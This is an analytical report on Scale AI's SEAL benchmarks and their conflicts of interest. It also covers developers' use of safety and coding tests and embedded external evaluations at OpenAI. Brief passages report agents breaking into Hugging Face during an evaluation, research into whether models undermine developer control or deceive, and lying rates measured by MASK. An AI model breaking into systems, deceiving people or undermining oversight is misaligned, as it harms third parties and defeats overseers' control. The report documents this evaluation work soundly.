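Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions cover subjects including molecular design, synthesis and purification. The questions are not openly malicious, because a graduate student and someone planning a poisoning could ask the same question about a synthesis.

Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. In a separate part of the study, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. This rise is an estimate of uplift, the help that a model gives someone beyond what they could do alone. With AI, the participants did about as well as the average model alone, so they may mostly have passed on the model's answers. Sehwag does not say in the announcement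 how many people took part or how they would have done with an ordinary search engine. The search engine comparison would be especially useful, since anyone planning an attack could already use one.

Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use, but, more surprisingly, this had little to do with whether they refused to answer. Sehwag told FedScoop that researchers would expect more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but that the models did not follow this pattern. The models' ratings of each risk's severity also agreed only weakly with those of experts.

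These results are hard to act on. Every question might come from an honest chemist, so answering it is not necessarily a failure, and a model that refused all 600 would be useless in a laboratory. The comparison with expert ratings is more helpful because it could show whether a model is cautious about the right questions. It is also the clearest test of safety. The 50% and 67% measure ability, and they would probably rise with the next generation of models whatever developers did about safety.

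Fenkell said that Scale had kept the questions private so that models would not have seen them. That protects the first round of results, but later rounds, as with GSM1k, will depend partly on trust in the developers of closed models.

### Singapore and nuclear policy

Scale has since published two more benchmarks with outside partners. In July 2026 it announced a collaboration with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. Their first benchmark, SG-LegalClarify, tests whether models ask for missing facts before answering questions about Singaporean law. For instance, a driver might ask about the penalty for speeding without saying how fast they were going.

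*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results for 19 models. Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions and left necessary facts out of 760 of them. Each of the 760 also has a complete version, which brings the total to 1,860 scenarios. Without web search, the models asked no questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts, and the best model met 69.8% of the mandatory marking criteria. Even with web search, models that had asked about every missing fact reached the right legal conclusion only 55.6% of the time. The benchmark tests reliability more than dangerous behaviour, but a confident wrong answer about the law can do harm.

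The other benchmark came from work with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that, on questions about how far to escalate a conflict, some of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons or a similar escalation about 23% of the time, and others about 8%. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States.

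The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions on average. Scale warned against treating the results as a verdict on any model, since the questions have no agreed right answers and the study could not explain the differences. The inconsistency is the easiest result to use, because an official who relies on a single answer could have got different advice by asking again.

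### Effects on government decisions

Li and colleagues hoped that WMDP would inform NIST's guidance on AI risk. They also suggested that a score above some threshold could lead to closer testing by biosecurity experts. On DualChem, Fenkell said it was the government's job to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions.

In announcing its chemistry, legal and nuclear benchmarks, Scale did not name any standard, purchase or other government decision based on the results. All three were less than six weeks old in early December 2026, so it is too soon to expect one. Officials in the United States and Singapore have helped Scale make tests, which goes some way towards the third step of Scale's argument, the adoption of tests as a common standard. An agency would come closer to that step if, for example, it required a DualChem result before buying a model for its laboratories.

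## Can Scale judge its own customers, and do developers use its tests?

Eight days before the SEAL Leaderboards opened in May 2024, Scale raised $1 billion at a valuation of nearly $14 billion. In the funding announcement, Scale AI (2024) promised to build on the testing it had done for companies, the Pentagon and the DEF CON contest. It also named OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as data customers, and Meta and Amazon as new investors. The first leaderboards ranked models from five developers, at least four of which (OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic) had been Scale's customers.

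SEAL's work also helped to sell Scale's testing service. On the service's sales page, Scale told developers that the White House had selected its red-teaming product and that SEAL's research would support new methods. The page links to the leaderboards and WMDP, and offers custom tests aimed at a model's particular problems, "enabling precise improvements via new training data". A developer can therefore pay Scale both to find a weakness and to supply the data to fix it.

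This gives Scale a reason to be honest with a customer in private, since each weakness it finds could lead to a sale. But in a public ranking, the customer would rather look good. Scale also gains most from finding weaknesses that more data can fix, whereas a test showing that a model is too dangerous to release doesn't lead anyone to buy training data.

There are still good reasons for the arrangement. Scale already recruits chemists, lawyers and programmers for its data business and can have the same people work on tests. Sales are a steadier source of money than research grants. Liu says that Scale sees how developers build models and how customers use them, which few outside testers do. Scale has also sold to several rivals at once, so an obvious favour to one would have angered the others.

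Readers can't judge from these advantages whether a particular ranking is fair. When it launched the leaderboards, Scale AI promised "neutrality and integrity" and quoted Craig Martell, who described the company as independent. Martell had headed the Pentagon office that gave Scale its testing contract.

### Can honest annotators still be biased?

Bansal and Maini (2024) argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that a company like Scale could favour its customers without meaning to. If the same people write a model's training answers and later judge its output, they may prefer that model because it answers the way they would. Maini was also working at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, so the criticism came partly from Scale's own industry.

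To estimate the size of the effect, the two researchers used language models in place of two companies' annotators. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (Model A) and another on Claude's (Model B). Both copies then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which answers were better.

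| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The judges saw the same answers, but Model A's share of the wins was 11.6 percentage points higher when GPT-4o was judging. With about 800 comparisons, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Changing the judge moved each model's rating by about 44 points on a chess-style scale, more than the leads of 5 to 20 points that developers have boasted about.

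The gap doesn't reveal which judge was biased. Suppose an impartial judge would prefer Model A in a share q of cases, GPT-4o's bias adds a to that share, and Claude's bias subtracts b. Then

(q + a) − (q − b) = a + b = 11.6 points.

The experiment measures only the two judges' combined bias. Nearly all of it was Claude's if the two models were equally good, but all of it was GPT-4o's if Claude's verdict was correct.

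Bansal and Maini report a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. The percentages differ because the researchers divide by each model's total votes, and Model B had more. The difference in votes is 93 in both cases (407 − 314 and 489 − 396), because every vote that one model loses goes to the other. The gap between the percentages therefore doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that it may come from how the two judges evaluate answers.

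The effect at Scale would probably be smaller. Language models tend to favour their own writing, and GPT-4o wrote all of Model A's training answers, whereas thousands of people with different habits produce Scale's data. The experiment also used only one pair of judges and nothing from Scale. Annotators' taste matters only in tests where scores depend on it, which could include Scale's first coding and Spanish rankings but not maths problems, because their right answers are the same whoever wrote the training data.

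Bansal and Maini would prefer that organisations involved in training models did not also evaluate them. Failing that, they propose a "Financial Incentive Statement", in which an evaluator declares its business with the developers it ranks. Scale does not appear to have adopted one. It said it funded the leaderboards itself, and it advertises its best-known customers elsewhere. But readers would have to compare those customers with the leaderboards to see which ranked developers do business with Scale, and they still wouldn't learn how much each one spends.

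### The Meta deal

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% non-voting stake, and Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2026). Yue, SEAL's first head, later joined Meta too.

Other customers worried first about confidentiality, because a data supplier knows what its clients are trying to teach their models, and Meta competes with many of Scale's clients. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale within days of the deal, and cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave. OpenAI said it had already been winding down the work because it needed more specialised data, and that Scale met only a small fraction of its needs. But the week before, its chief financial officer had indicated that OpenAI meant to keep working with Scale. The deal may have sped up a departure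 that was already under way.

Scale assured customers that it remained independent and would protect their data, but Business Insider reported the same month that Scale had left client documents publicly accessible. About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its workforce. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a public ranking meant to help businesses choose a model. According to a report carried by OODA Loop, the ranking could widen Scale's influence at a time when the company was losing customers.

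The deal weakened one conflict of interest in SEAL's tests and created another. Scale has less reason to please OpenAI if OpenAI buys little from it. But Meta now owns nearly half of Scale and competes with most of the other developers that Scale ranks. Meta can't use its shares to outvote anyone, which is some protection, though Scale's managers still have a reason to favor their largest investor.

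Scale Labs designed DistressBench to measure how well a model supports someone in a crisis. In late 2026, two of Meta's Muse Spark models held the top two places, with scores of 88.4 and 84.9. There is no sign that Scale favoured them, and models from Google and OpenAI led its new test of visual reasoning. But a hospital using DistressBench to choose a chatbot should know that Meta owns 49% of Scale.

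### Selling to governments

Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became Scale's chief executive on 10 August 2026. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) saw the appointment as a sign of the company's shift from data to applications.

In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which helps AI labs refine and evaluate their models. Scale confirmed the cuts, which Business Insider first reported, but said it was still investing in that business, according to Faisal's (2026) *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the labs that the team served, so those two may not have left Scale entirely. Recent customers for Scale's applications include the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher.

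If Scale depends less on AI developers for its income, it risks less by annoying them. But government work creates another conflict of interest. Mohamed writes in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* that Scale has built AI systems for government partners in dozens of deployments, and treats the underlying model as a part that an agency can swap every few months. Scale would then lose little from a test showing that one model is unsafe, because it could use another, but it could lose a contract if a test showed that every leading model gives unreliable military advice. Scale did publish unflattering results about all the models in its nuclear-policy benchmark, which is evidence that it can resist this pressure.

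Scale's national loyalty is harder to reconcile with neutrality. Fenkell wrote in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (December 2026) that Scale refuses to sell data to Chinese labs and that supporting US national security matters more to the company than revenue. This may reassure the Pentagon, but it is a reason to doubt Scale's judgments of Chinese models, however careful its measurements are, and could make its tests harder to adopt as a worldwide standard.

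### What developers do with the scores

Liu wrote that leading labs cite SEAL's benchmarks "across major model releases and system cards". A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. He is right about releases, at least for tests of ability. Anthropic reported a Remote Labor Index score when it launched Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has reported scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that Scale built.

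Developers have made some use of safety benchmarks too. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported a MASK result in its model card for Grok 4. The company's risk management framework of the same month required a lying rate below 50% on MASK for deployment, which is a low bar. The framework is still the clearest case of a developer tying a release to a test that SEAL helped to build.

Scale's SWE-Bench Pro uses past changes to real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the change, and it passes if its version satisfies new automatic checks without breaking anything that worked before. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended that other developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI itself had put together.

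OpenAI audited 138 problems from its own test that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found that 59.4% were seriously flawed. It also found that every leading model it examined could recall the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. Contamination was rarer and milder on Scale's SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word, and Scale's care about contamination had won OpenAI over.

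OpenAI later audited Scale's test as well, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. By the time it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher made the final decisions, and this review found 200 broken tasks. Experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249. Some checks required details that the task description left out, while others were so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass.

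A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 66% by the engineers' count. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the test. Lenient checks explain some of this, but the engineers named them as the most common fault in only 9.4% of all tasks. The model probably also met some unstated requirements by guessing from the surrounding code or remembering the original fix.

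OpenAI could find these faults because the tasks were public. SWE-Bench Pro also includes tasks from private code, and outsiders would have much more trouble finding faults in those.

The faults matter for safety because OpenAI says benchmark results inform its deployment decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. SWE-Bench Pro may therefore have influenced such decisions for a few months. But OpenAI did not name a release it had delayed or a safeguard it had changed because of the scores. Liu, who had good reason to publicize an example, mentioned only citations and OpenAI's recommendation. Scale's paid testing may have led to changes that its customers kept confidential, but outsiders can't credit it for those.

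### Testing a model and auditing a company

OpenAI has used outside testers other than Scale for its most serious risks. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its safety work from the inside. The programme's rules cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people moving between an evaluator and a developer.

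These groups will do work that a published benchmark can't. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to undermine their developer's control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The non-profit Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

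Timing is one reason to test from the inside. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. That conclusion is hard to dispute, though Apollo stands to gain from it. A leaderboard that ranks models already on sale comes even later than pre-release testing.

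*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a process in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. A test such as DualChem can show how often a model answers chemistry questions that have a harmful use. An auditor would also ask whether the company monitors its staff's use of the model, how well it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model.

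The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to an audit than anything SEAL has published. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI, and METR assessed each company as a whole.

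Scale would struggle to meet the proposal's standards of independence. These include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between evaluators and developers in either direction. Scale sells data to developers, and Meta owns almost half of the company. Under a cooling-off rule, Yue would have had to wait between running a lab that ranked Meta's models and working for Meta. Europe may soon have its own rules. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), its AI Office asked for advice on how independent outside evaluators should be. A strict standard could exclude Scale from those evaluations.

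The embedded assessors have conflicts of interest and limits of their own. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

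All this access depends on OpenAI's consent. Scale sees much less of how a company works, but it can test a model already on sale and publish a bad score without the developer's approval.
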